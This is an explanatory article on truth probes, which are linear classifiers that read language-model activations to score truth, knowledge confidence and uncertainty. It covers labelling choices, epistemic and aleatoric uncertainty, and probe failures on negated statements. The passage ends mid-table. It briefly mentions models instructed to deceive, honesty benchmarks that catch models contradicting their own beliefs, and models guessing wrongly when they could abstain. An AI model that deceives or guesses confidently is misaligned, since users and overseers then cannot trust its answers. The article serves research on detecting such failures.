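# Truth probes with several outputs: reading truth, knowledge and uncertainty separately inside language models

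## What a truth probe is and what one score leaves out

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a statement, and scores whether the statement is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's text is a poor guide to its reliability. Models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, and they can get a question wrong in one phrasing after getting it right in another. Most truth probes return a single number between 0 and 1, which has to cover several situations that call for different responses.

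### From activations to a score

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

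To probe the sentence "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", a researcher runs it through the model and copies out one activation, h. The usual choice is the activation at the last word or the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. A linear probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

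Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant that shifts the total up or down. Suppose activations had only three entries, with h = (2, 1, −1), w = (0.5, 0, −1) and b = 0. The total is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the sigmoid turns 2 into 0.88. A total of 0 gives exactly 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. When the training labels are "true" and "false", w is a truth direction, and activations further along it get higher scores.

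There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression starts from arbitrary weights, compares the resulting scores with the labels of a few hundred or thousand statements, and adjusts w and b until the labels are as probable as it can make them. The other way needs no adjusting at all. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

w = (mean of h over true statements) − (mean of h over false statements)

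Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even on clean data, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe in *The Geometry of Truth*. If the statements also vary in another feature whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression will tilt w to cancel the interference. The tilted w separates the labelled examples well but no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means still does, as long as the other feature varies independently of the labels.

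The labels determine what the direction measures, whichever method a researcher uses. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) applies the same subtraction to attempts to solve problems, with "pass" and "fail" in place of "true" and "false", and gets a direction for correctness. Changing the labels in this way might make it possible to read several quantities from one activation.

A few tools recur in this literature. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false". Cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), compares two directions u and v by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions with 4,096 entries each nearly always have a cosine similarity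 close to 0. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes, and erasure means removing a direction or subspace from them to see what information is lost.

The method used to find a truth direction affects how well that direction steers a model. Marks and Tegmark took truth directions from statements about cities and their negations, added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, and measured how far the model moved towards labelling those statements true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.33 and the one from the difference of means scored 0.85.

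### The first truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and trained a probe to give them scores p⁺ and p⁻ using two penalties. The first, [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², pushes the two scores to add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by scoring every statement 0.5, so the second, min(p⁺, p⁻)², pushes the lower score in each pair towards 0. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. Something inside the model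 tracked the right answer better than its output did, though it may not have been knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method picks up whichever feature differs most prominently between the paired statements, which may not be the one the researcher wants.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced labels in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They wrote or collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, from cities to chemical elements, and trained a small neural network (not a linear probe) on five topics at a time to classify the sixth. At the best layer it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b, an earlier Meta model, and 83% on Llama 2. Marks and Tegmark then returned to linear probes and used cleaner data, made up of short sentences built on fixed templates. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons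 of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Later work has asked why a truth direction exists. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced one in a one-layer toy model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. True statements in its training text tended to appear near other true statements, so telling true from false helped the model predict what came next.

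All three early studies assume that the model has some information about each statement. The second penalty of Burns and colleagues forces the probe to decide which statement in every pair is true. Azaria and Mitchell wanted statements based on information in the model's training data, and Marks and Tegmark kept their main datasets to statements that the models were very likely to understand. These choices were sensible for testing whether a truth direction exists, but they mean that nobody had trained these probes on statements about which the model had no information.

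### What a score of 0.5 can mean

A probe score of 0.5 can mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad at telling true from false, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*). An uncertain model may have either no information or conflicting information.

One test sentence, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," illustrates the case where a model has no information. Both names are invented, so no model can have learned anything about them.

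"Pluto is a planet" is an example of conflicting information. Astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, so a model trained on both older and newer text has seen a lot of support for each side. It differs from the Staakess example in the amount of evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) expresses this difference with counts of evidence for two classes. Counts of (1, 1) represent a lack of evidence and counts of (50, 50) represent conflicting evidence, but both give a probability of 0.5. Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a prediction is, is also one bit in both cases because it depends only on the probabilities. The total count does differ, and dividing the number of classes by it gives 2/2 = 1 for the first pair and 2/100 = 0.02 for the second. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the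 same point with a light switch. A 50% chance of "on" may describe a bulb that is on half the time or an observer who has no idea. The paper's remedy is to allow belief to be assigned to "on or off" as a whole, as a measure of ignorance.

A weak probe is harder to detect, because one has to show that the model holds information the probe missed. Scores that Azaria and Mitchell report for a few individual sentences suggest a possible example. Their classifier gave "The Earth is flat" 0.03, which is confident and right, but it gave "The world is round and rotates" only 0.62. It would be odd for the model to hold firm information on the Earth's flatness and almost none on its roundness, so the middling score probably reflects the classifier. A score of 0.5 is also not a natural midpoint. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, counting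 every score above 0.5 as true gave 64% accuracy at the best layer. A cut-off of 0.88, chosen using part of the sentences, gave 71% on the rest. For those sentences, a score of 0.5 was closer to "probably false" than to "don't know".

A statement with no support in the model's knowledge does not always score near 0.5. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that a two-way probe can confidently label sentences like the one about Staakess true or false, so looking only for middling scores will miss some of them.

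Another case is the confident error, in which the model's prediction is concentrated on one wrong answer. Azaria and Mitchell give the example "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger." Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so once a model has produced the words "the republic of", it can no longer finish the sentence correctly, and "Niger" fits well. The model's uncertainty about the next word may then be very low, but a truth score should also be low because the sentence is false. Anyone who used low uncertainty as a sign of truth would accept the sentence.

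Such errors are not rare. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model consistently answered correctly and asked them again in a slightly different prompt. In one version, the prompt came from a child asking for help with a school project. They kept the cases where the model now answered incorrectly, then chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above that threshold. Missing knowledge does not explain these errors, since the models could answer all of the questions.

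### One number per quantity

The proposal is therefore to report three numbers: how likely the statement is to be true, how strongly the model's knowledge supports a verdict, and how widely its prediction is spread. The idea is nearly as old as truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell suggested in their limitations section that a system could have several outcomes, deleting a statement when the classifier labels it false and marking it for caution when the model is unsure.

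The list would still be needed even if the truth score were perfect. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort a model's factual errors into four kinds, by whether the model holds the correct answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. A perfect truth score would give all four the same low number, because all are false statements, but they call for different fixes. If the model lacks the answer, the fix is to give it a source to look it up in, and if it holds the answer, the fix is to help it produce that answer.

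A good set of readings for the four example sentences might look like this. The Tiztoutine row assumes that the model has stored the right country.

| Statement | Situation | Truth | Knowledge confidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. | No information | About 0.5 | Low | High |
| Pluto is a planet. | Conflicting information | About 0.5 | Depends on the definition | High |
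| The world is round and rotates. | Weak probe (actual score 0.62) | Near 1 | High | Low |
| Tiztoutine is located in the republic of Niger. | Confident error | Near 0 | High | Low |

If knowledge confidence measures only support for a single verdict, it is low for both Pluto and Staakess, so the list fails to separate them, though the evidence counts do so easily. One solution is to offer an extra answer. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which samples a language model's beliefs about scientific hypotheses, lets the model choose "cannot comment" when it has no relevant evidence and keeps "uncertain" for evidence that points both ways.

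We also don't yet know whether a model's activations hold these quantities separately enough for probes to read each one. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly perpendicular, which is somewhat encouraging. But a cosine near 0 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because noisy estimates of the same direction can also be far apart.

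The practical need remains even as models have improved. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, gave wrong answers to 59% of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly. It gave partly right answers or none to the other 41%. This rate is defined in Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test in which models are told beforehand that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

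The same model answered the second-highest share of questions correctly among all those tested, so a model that knows many facts can still guess when it doesn't know the answer. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and guessed on 81% of the rest, while the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but guessed on 26% of the rest. A probe might flag such guesses before they reach a reader, but it needs the model's activations, which outsiders cannot get for GPT-6.2 Astra. Research on truth probes therefore mostly uses smaller models with public weights.

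## Defining the quantities and choosing labels for them

Reading several quantities from one activation requires a separate set of labels for each. There are at least seven such quantities, and researchers often call several of them "confidence" or "uncertainty" without distinguishing them.

| Quantity | Definition | How researchers make the label | Needs the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether a statement matches the world | Look the statement up in a reference source | Yes |
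| Correctness | Whether the model's own answer is right | Let the model answer once and grade it | Yes |
| Estimated accuracy | Share of repeated samples in which the model is right | Sample many answers to one question and grade each | Yes |
| Uncertainty | How widely the model's prediction spreads over possible answers | Compute the entropy over answer options, or over sampled answers grouped by meaning | No |
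| Knowledge confidence | How strongly the model's stored knowledge supports one verdict, as opposed to none | Contrast statements about familiar things with statements about invented ones | No, but it takes a guess about what the model has learned |
| Stated confidence | The confidence a model reports when asked | Ask the model how sure it is and record the reply | No |
| Commit or abstain | Whether the model answers or declines | Allow the model to decline and record what it does | No |

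Truth is a property of a statement, so "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false whichever model reads it. Two models can differ in correctness on the same question, because correctness is a property of each model's answer. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) made correctness labels by giving four models about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. It took the option each model gave the highest probability as that model's answer and marked it right or wrong. The paper calls the result a measure of uncertainty, although the labels record whether the answers were correct.

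Grading takes more care when the answers are free text. Exact matching marks "$0.10" as wrong if the reference answer is "10 cents", while a grader that compares meanings accepts it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers and noted that the grading rule is often unstated, even though people compare the resulting scores.

Knowledge confidence is the hardest to label, because nobody has a list of what a model doesn't know. Invented names like Staakess avoid this problem, but they only represent a complete lack of information, not patchy knowledge of a real but obscure town or conflicting information about Pluto.

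Stated confidence and abstention are easy to record, but stated confidence can shift with the wording of the request, and abstention depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.75 for c = 3. A model that is 60% likely to be right should answer in the first case and decline in the second, so an abstention label reflects both the model's chance of being right and the scoring rule.

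### Accuracy and entropy over ten samples

Estimated accuracy and uncertainty are easy to confuse because researchers can compute both from the same samples. If a share pᵢ of the samples gives answer i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats. Here are some possible results of asking a model the same question ten times:

| Ten sampled answers | Estimated accuracy | Entropy (nats) |
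|---|---|---|
| All right | 1 | 0 |
| All the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Ten different answers, one of them right | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Five right, five the same wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| One right, nine the same wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.33 |

In the third row, each of the ten answers has a share of 0.1 and contributes 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23, for a total of 2.30.

In general, neither entropy nor accuracy can be calculated from the other. The first two rows have the same entropy but opposite accuracies, and the third and fifth have the same accuracy but very different entropies. The exception is that an accuracy of 1 forces the entropy to be 0. The two quantities are still correlated in practice, so entropy is somewhat useful for predicting errors.

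Ten samples give only rough labels. A model with a 90% chance of answering correctly gets all ten right about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so a label of 1 doesn't mean the model never fails. The entropy of ten samples also can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, even if more sampling would produce a hundred different answers.

In free text, different wordings of the same answer also inflate the entropy. If five samples read "10 cents" and five read "$0.10", the entropy over wordings is 0.69, although the model has given the same answer every time. Semantic entropy, a measure from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, removes this effect. To compute it, researchers sample several answers, group those that imply each other, add up the probability in each group, and take the entropy over groups. The example has only one group, so its semantic entropy is 0. A second language model usually judges which answers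 imply each other, and its mistakes carry over into the label. Sampling and comparing answers is also slow, so some researchers compute semantic entropy once for a training set and then train a probe to predict it from a single activation.

Dakhmouche and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy and a probe trained on graded answers predict whether a model answers trivia questions correctly. The probe had an AUROC of 0.877 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.896 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.829 and 0.791 for semantic entropy. The probe's better performance was to be expected, because it was trained on the same kind of label that the test used, while semantic entropy is 0 both for a model that is always right and for one that always repeats the same mistake. The comparison therefore isn't evidence that semantic entropy is a bad measure of spread.

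### Where to look for uncertainty

Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictive state, and confidence as the model's belief that its answer is correct. Researchers can test confidence against ground truth by checking whether 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. They can't test spread this way, because even if ten samples give ten different answers, no fact about the world makes that spread too large or too small.

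A researcher can test an entropy probe against the entropy of fresh samples, but this only shows that the probe predicts one kind of spread. When asked for an opinion, a model may spread its token probabilities over many phrasings even though all its answers take the same side, so high token entropy can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about the position.

Liang and colleagues distinguish four places to look in the computation: the separate updates that the parts of each layer add to the residual stream, the activation itself, the probabilities for the next token, and a distribution over meanings, which comes from grouping whole answers. Each can be computed from the one before, but every step loses information. For example, the model rescales its final activation before converting it to probabilities, so two activations that differ only in length give the same probabilities.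 If the quantity of interest depended on that length, no method that uses only the probabilities could recover it. A probe on activations could in principle, though it might need many labelled examples.

To see how much this matters, they trained classifiers to predict correctness from growing sets of features. For the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, AUROC was 0.922 using only the meanings of 20 sampled answers. It rose to 0.929 after adding token probabilities and to 0.965 after adding activations, then fell to 0.960 after adding the separate updates. The slight drop suggests that a classifier can't always use the extra information it is given. For Llama-3.1-8B the activations added only 0.008, so the benefit varies considerably between models. In Qwen2.5 the activations helped most with confident errors, which are hard to detect from the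 output alone.

They also found that 146 of the 159 papers test their scores against correctness. Of the 41 methods that read activations, 34 estimate something defined at the output, such as whether the answer is right. So the probes that the literature calls uncertainty probes are usually correctness probes. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question ten times, a good correctness probe would indicate that the answer is wrong, while a good entropy probe would indicate low uncertainty because the answers agree.

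### Ignorance and ambiguity

A model may spread its prediction over several continuations because it lacks knowledge or because several are acceptable. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts about a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is more or less one right continuation, so a model that spreads its prediction is missing a fact. Its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would reduce it. After "Vänern is", many continuations fit, so even a perfectly informed model would spread its prediction. That uncertainty is called aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice.

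The standard way to separate them is to imagine many versions of the model, with different parameters θ, that are all plausible given the training data. For a question x and an answer y,

H[y | x] = E_θ[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I[y; θ | x]

The left side is the entropy of the average of all versions' predictions. The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the average entropy of each version's prediction. The second term, the epistemic part, is the mutual information, which measures how much the versions disagree.

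If two equally plausible versions each give "Sweden" and "Finland" a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 0.69, each version's own entropy is also 0.69, and the epistemic part is 0. If one version is certain of Sweden and the other of Finland, the average probabilities are still 0.5 each and the total entropy is still 0.69, but each version's own entropy is 0, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

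Training a language model produces only one set of parameters, and training hundreds more would be too expensive. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that no workable estimate of the mutual information exists for models of this size. They instead split the variance of the predicted probability into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and approximate the epistemic part by how sharply that probability changes when the parameters change slightly. When they used these measures to predict whether a chain of reasoning would end in the right answer, the epistemic measure did slightly worse than the aleatoric ones, which is a little surprising if one thinks errors are mainly due to missing knowledge.

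The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what information is available. Someone who knew a coin's exact motion could predict a toss that looks random to everyone else. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) concludes that uncertainty is epistemic if some available step would reduce it. It criticises earlier work that measured how much a clarifying question reduces entropy and then called that reduction aleatoric. Uncertainty that can be removed by asking the user is reducible, so by definition it isn't aleatoric.

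Labels based on accuracy and entropy don't distinguish an ambiguous question from a gap in the model's knowledge. Suppose a model answers "Who was president when the Berlin Wall fell?" with "Bush" five times and "Mitterrand" five times. If the reference answer is "Bush", its estimated accuracy is 0.5 and its entropy is 0.69 nats, the same values it would get by splitting its answers evenly between a right answer and a wrong one. But the model may know both presidents and be unsure only which country the question is about.

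*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) offers evidence that the difference is useful. It reports that information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every model and uncertainty measure tested. Other researchers try to keep ambiguity out of the data. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that well-curated question sets contain so little ambiguity that it can be ignored, though it notes that some probably remains. A related problem is that a probe that separates answerable from unanswerable questions may respond more to the question than to what the model knows. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats such probes as measures of aleatoric uncertainty.

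### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz and colleagues labelled epistemic uncertainty with fewer resources by running a small and a large model on the same text and looking at the tokens where the small one was uncertain. If the large model was confident there, they assumed the token was knowable and labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model was uncertain too, they labelled it "aleatoric-like".

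One experiment used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, as the small model and a 65-billion-parameter model as the large one. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so the large model couldn't have memorised them. Since the two models' entropies rise and fall together, a probe could have scored well just by reading the small model's entropy. To prevent this, the researchers kept only tokens where that entropy was between 2 and 3, and balanced the two classes so that the preceding word didn't help predict the class.

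A linear probe on the small model's activations then predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. Without further training, the same probe scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the test left out tokens where the large model's entropy was neither near zero nor in the same range as the small model's. When those tokens were included, accuracy fell from around 85% to about 75%.

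They also tried a method that needs no labels. They put a candidate answer in front of the prompt and checked whether the model copied it, on the theory that a model that lacks a fact will copy the answer, while a model that predicts many possible continuations won't. The method gave an AUROC of 0.68 for the same pair of models but failed on Pythia, another family of open models.

The main weakness of the labels is that the large model also has gaps in its knowledge. If neither model has learned a fact, both are uncertain, and the label is "aleatoric-like", as though the question had no definite answer. Sentences about very obscure places would therefore tend to get the wrong label, and these are the sentences where an accurate reading of knowledge confidence matters most.

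*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) returns to comparing several models of the same size, known as an ensemble. It shows that disagreement between the models reveals only part of what they are missing. If every model is wrongly certain that Vänern is in Finland, they don't disagree, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero. The part that disagreement reveals seems to grow with model size, but this estimate depends on how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows exactly. For the larger public models tested, disagreement was a better guide to missing knowledge than entropy or a linear probe like the one Ahdritz and colleagues used. However, the paper judged this against a stronger reference model, so the result has some of the same weakness as the older labels.

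Ensembles are also hard to obtain. Copies of one model that share the first half of their training and then continue separately disagree roughly 63% less than independently trained models, according to a formula that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to their experiments. Someone who downloads a single model and fine-tunes a few copies will probably underestimate the gaps in the model's knowledge.

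### World labels and the model's beliefs

Truth labels are simpler to make, but they record what is true in the world, which may differ from what the model holds to be true. Suppose a model's training text repeatedly put the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine in Niger. The label for "Tiztoutine is in Niger" would be "false", but if the model has anything like a belief about the sentence, it believes it. If the probe's training set contained many such sentences, the probe would be learning from labels that contradict the beliefs it is supposed to read.

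The usual solution is to train on easy facts, which a model almost certainly has right. But as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the true statements in such a set tend also to be the ones that are easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe that had learned any of these properties would pass the same tests. Harder or more disputed statements would help to separate these properties from truth, but it is much less clear what the model believes about those statements, so no choice of statements avoids both problems.

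Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating a readout as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires the readout to be right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires it to give a sentence and its negation opposite verdicts, to give rewordings the same verdict, and to work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity requires one way of reading the activations to work across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. To test use, one could push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain.

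They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. In earlier work they tested the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell built. On common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences, so its high accuracy on the original data was weak evidence that it measured belief. The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues starts from coherence, but a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be roughly coherent. Uniformity is a more practical requirement. A model could in theory track truth differently in every subject, but we would then have no way to read its beliefs on a new subject.

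*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applies these conditions to its own truth classifiers. It concludes that they meet the conditions of accuracy and use and partly meet coherence, and that the evidence supports uniformity. Part of that evidence is that the classifications stay stable when a model is instructed to deceive. This is good evidence that the classifiers aren't just reading the model's planned output, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information they read. Showing that would require an intervention like the one with the umbrella.

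Some evidence suggests that truth probes don't merely track popular belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separated false statements people believed in past eras from other falsehoods. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the two probes seem to pick up different properties. The paper still warns that its truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

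Belief labels can also come from the model's behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, credits a model with a belief when the model answers several related questions consistently, whether or not the belief is true. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, similarly find it useful to describe highly capable models as having a hidden belief, which is inferred from their outputs.

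Behavioural labels are useful for catching a model that contradicts its own beliefs. They are less useful for catching honest mistakes. If a model consistently puts Tiztoutine in Niger, the sentence placing it there gets the label "believes it", and a perfect belief probe would match the model's belief. World labels mark that sentence as false, but a probe can learn to flag it only if its activations differ in some way from those of true sentences. The two kinds of label nearly always coincide on easy facts, so a high score on them doesn't show which kind a probe has learned. Testing that requires statements that the model consistently gets wrong.

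## Training a truth direction and allowing for negation

Researchers generally train a truth direction by writing labelled statements, picking a token and a layer, fitting the direction, and testing it on held-out statements. Each choice affects what the direction measures. Probably the clearest example is the failure of early probes on sentences containing "not", which researchers explained by introducing a second direction.

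### From paired statements to a tested probe

Training sets usually match true statements with false ones built on the same template. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives the pair "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Only one word differs, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what the sentences share, such as topic and structure.

The sentences in such pairs still differ in more than truth, because the true one is usually also more predictable. Marks and Tegmark compared the truth of their statements with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave them. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary, so a probe could do well on either set just by detecting plausible text. For negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the likely ending tends to make the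 sentence false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where probable text tended to be false, which is good evidence that a truth direction isn't just a plausibility direction.

The best token to read is usually the full stop. It is the same token in both sentences, so any difference between the two activations must come from the model's processing of earlier words. Without a full stop, the last token is "star" or "planet", and the difference partly reflects which word it is. Vicidomini checked this at the embedding layer, where the model hasn't yet processed anything and a probe should have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the average across six models was 0.534.

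Marks and Tegmark chose which layer to probe by patching, which means replacing an activation from one run of the model with the matching activation from another. They gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and measured how strongly it favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE". Then they swapped in activations from a version about Toronto, one at a time. Swapping the activation at the city's name changed the answer, as expected, but so did swapping the one at the full stop, which apparently held information about the whole statement. They trained their probes on the full stop's activation at layer 15, the latest layer where that swap had a clear effect.

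A cheaper method is to compute, for each layer,

R = (|μ_true − μ|² + |μ_false − μ|²) / (V_true + V_false)

Here μ_true and μ_false are the mean activations of the true and false statements, μ is the overall mean, and V_true and V_false are the variances within the two groups. A high R means the groups are far apart relative to their spread. But Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that R peaks at different layers for different kinds of statement, so no single layer is best for all of them.

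To fit the direction, researchers subtract the mean activation from every example and then use logistic regression or the difference of means. When the test statements resemble the training statements, Marks and Tegmark correct the difference of means, w, by scoring an activation x as wᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. This moves the boundary between "true" and "false" to allow for other features, but w stays the same and can still be used for steering.

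Researchers typically hold back 20% to 30% of the statements for testing. Both statements in a pair should go on the same side of the split, since otherwise the test would include topics from the training set. Trying every layer and reporting the best one also inflates the score. Vicidomini measured this inflation in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by randomly swapping the labels within pairs and rerunning the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, 200 times. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 on the shuffled labels, compared with 0.938 on the real ones.

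As a further control, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the real weights, all four probes scored 1.0, so they were reading something the model had learned in training.

### The failure on negated statements

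A probe can pass all of these checks and still fail on a simple change of wording, such as negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30b, an older Meta model with 33 billion parameters, and trained it almost entirely on affirmative sentences. At the three layers they tried, it correctly classified only 37% to 41% of negated scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and 43% to 56% of negated statements about companies.

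Five of these six results on negated statements are below 50%. A classifier that found no information in the activations would be right about half the time. Reversing every verdict of a classifier that is right 37% of the time would make it right 63% of the time, so the activations did contain information about the negated statements, but the classifier associated it with the wrong labels.

Levinstein and Herrmann next added negated statements about one topic to the training data and tested on negated statements about the other. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere. That seems right, but this second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In the scientific facts version, the training data had 550 negated statements and about 16,000 others,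 so a classifier could label nearly all of it correctly while ignoring negation.

Marks and Tegmark studied the same problem later in 2023 by plotting activations. In most of their datasets, true and false statements formed separate clusters, and the line from the false cluster to the true one often pointed the same way for different topics. The main exception was negation. The line for statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the line for their negations at layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The two lines pointed in opposite directions in earlier layers and the same way in later ones.

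They suggested that the activations contain a truth feature and a second feature, which might be something like "close association". This second feature would be present whenever a sentence mentions both Beijing and China, with or without "not". It would correlate with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones, so training on both kinds should stop a probe from relying on it. Such training did improve generalisation, mainly to other negated statements.

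### One direction for truth and one that depends on polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a simple model in 2024. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation a is then approximately

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the mean activation for the topic. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and true statements are further along it than false ones whatever their polarity. The vector t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. For affirmative statements τp equals τ, so true statements are further along t_P. For negated statements τp equals −τ, so false statements are.

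An example with two-entry activations shows how this makes a probe fail. Suppose μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A probe trained only on the two affirmative statements learns the direction from (−1, −2) to (1, 2), so its weights are w = (1, 2), up to a scale factor.

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score with w = (1, 2) | Score with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
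| Paris is in Japan. | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

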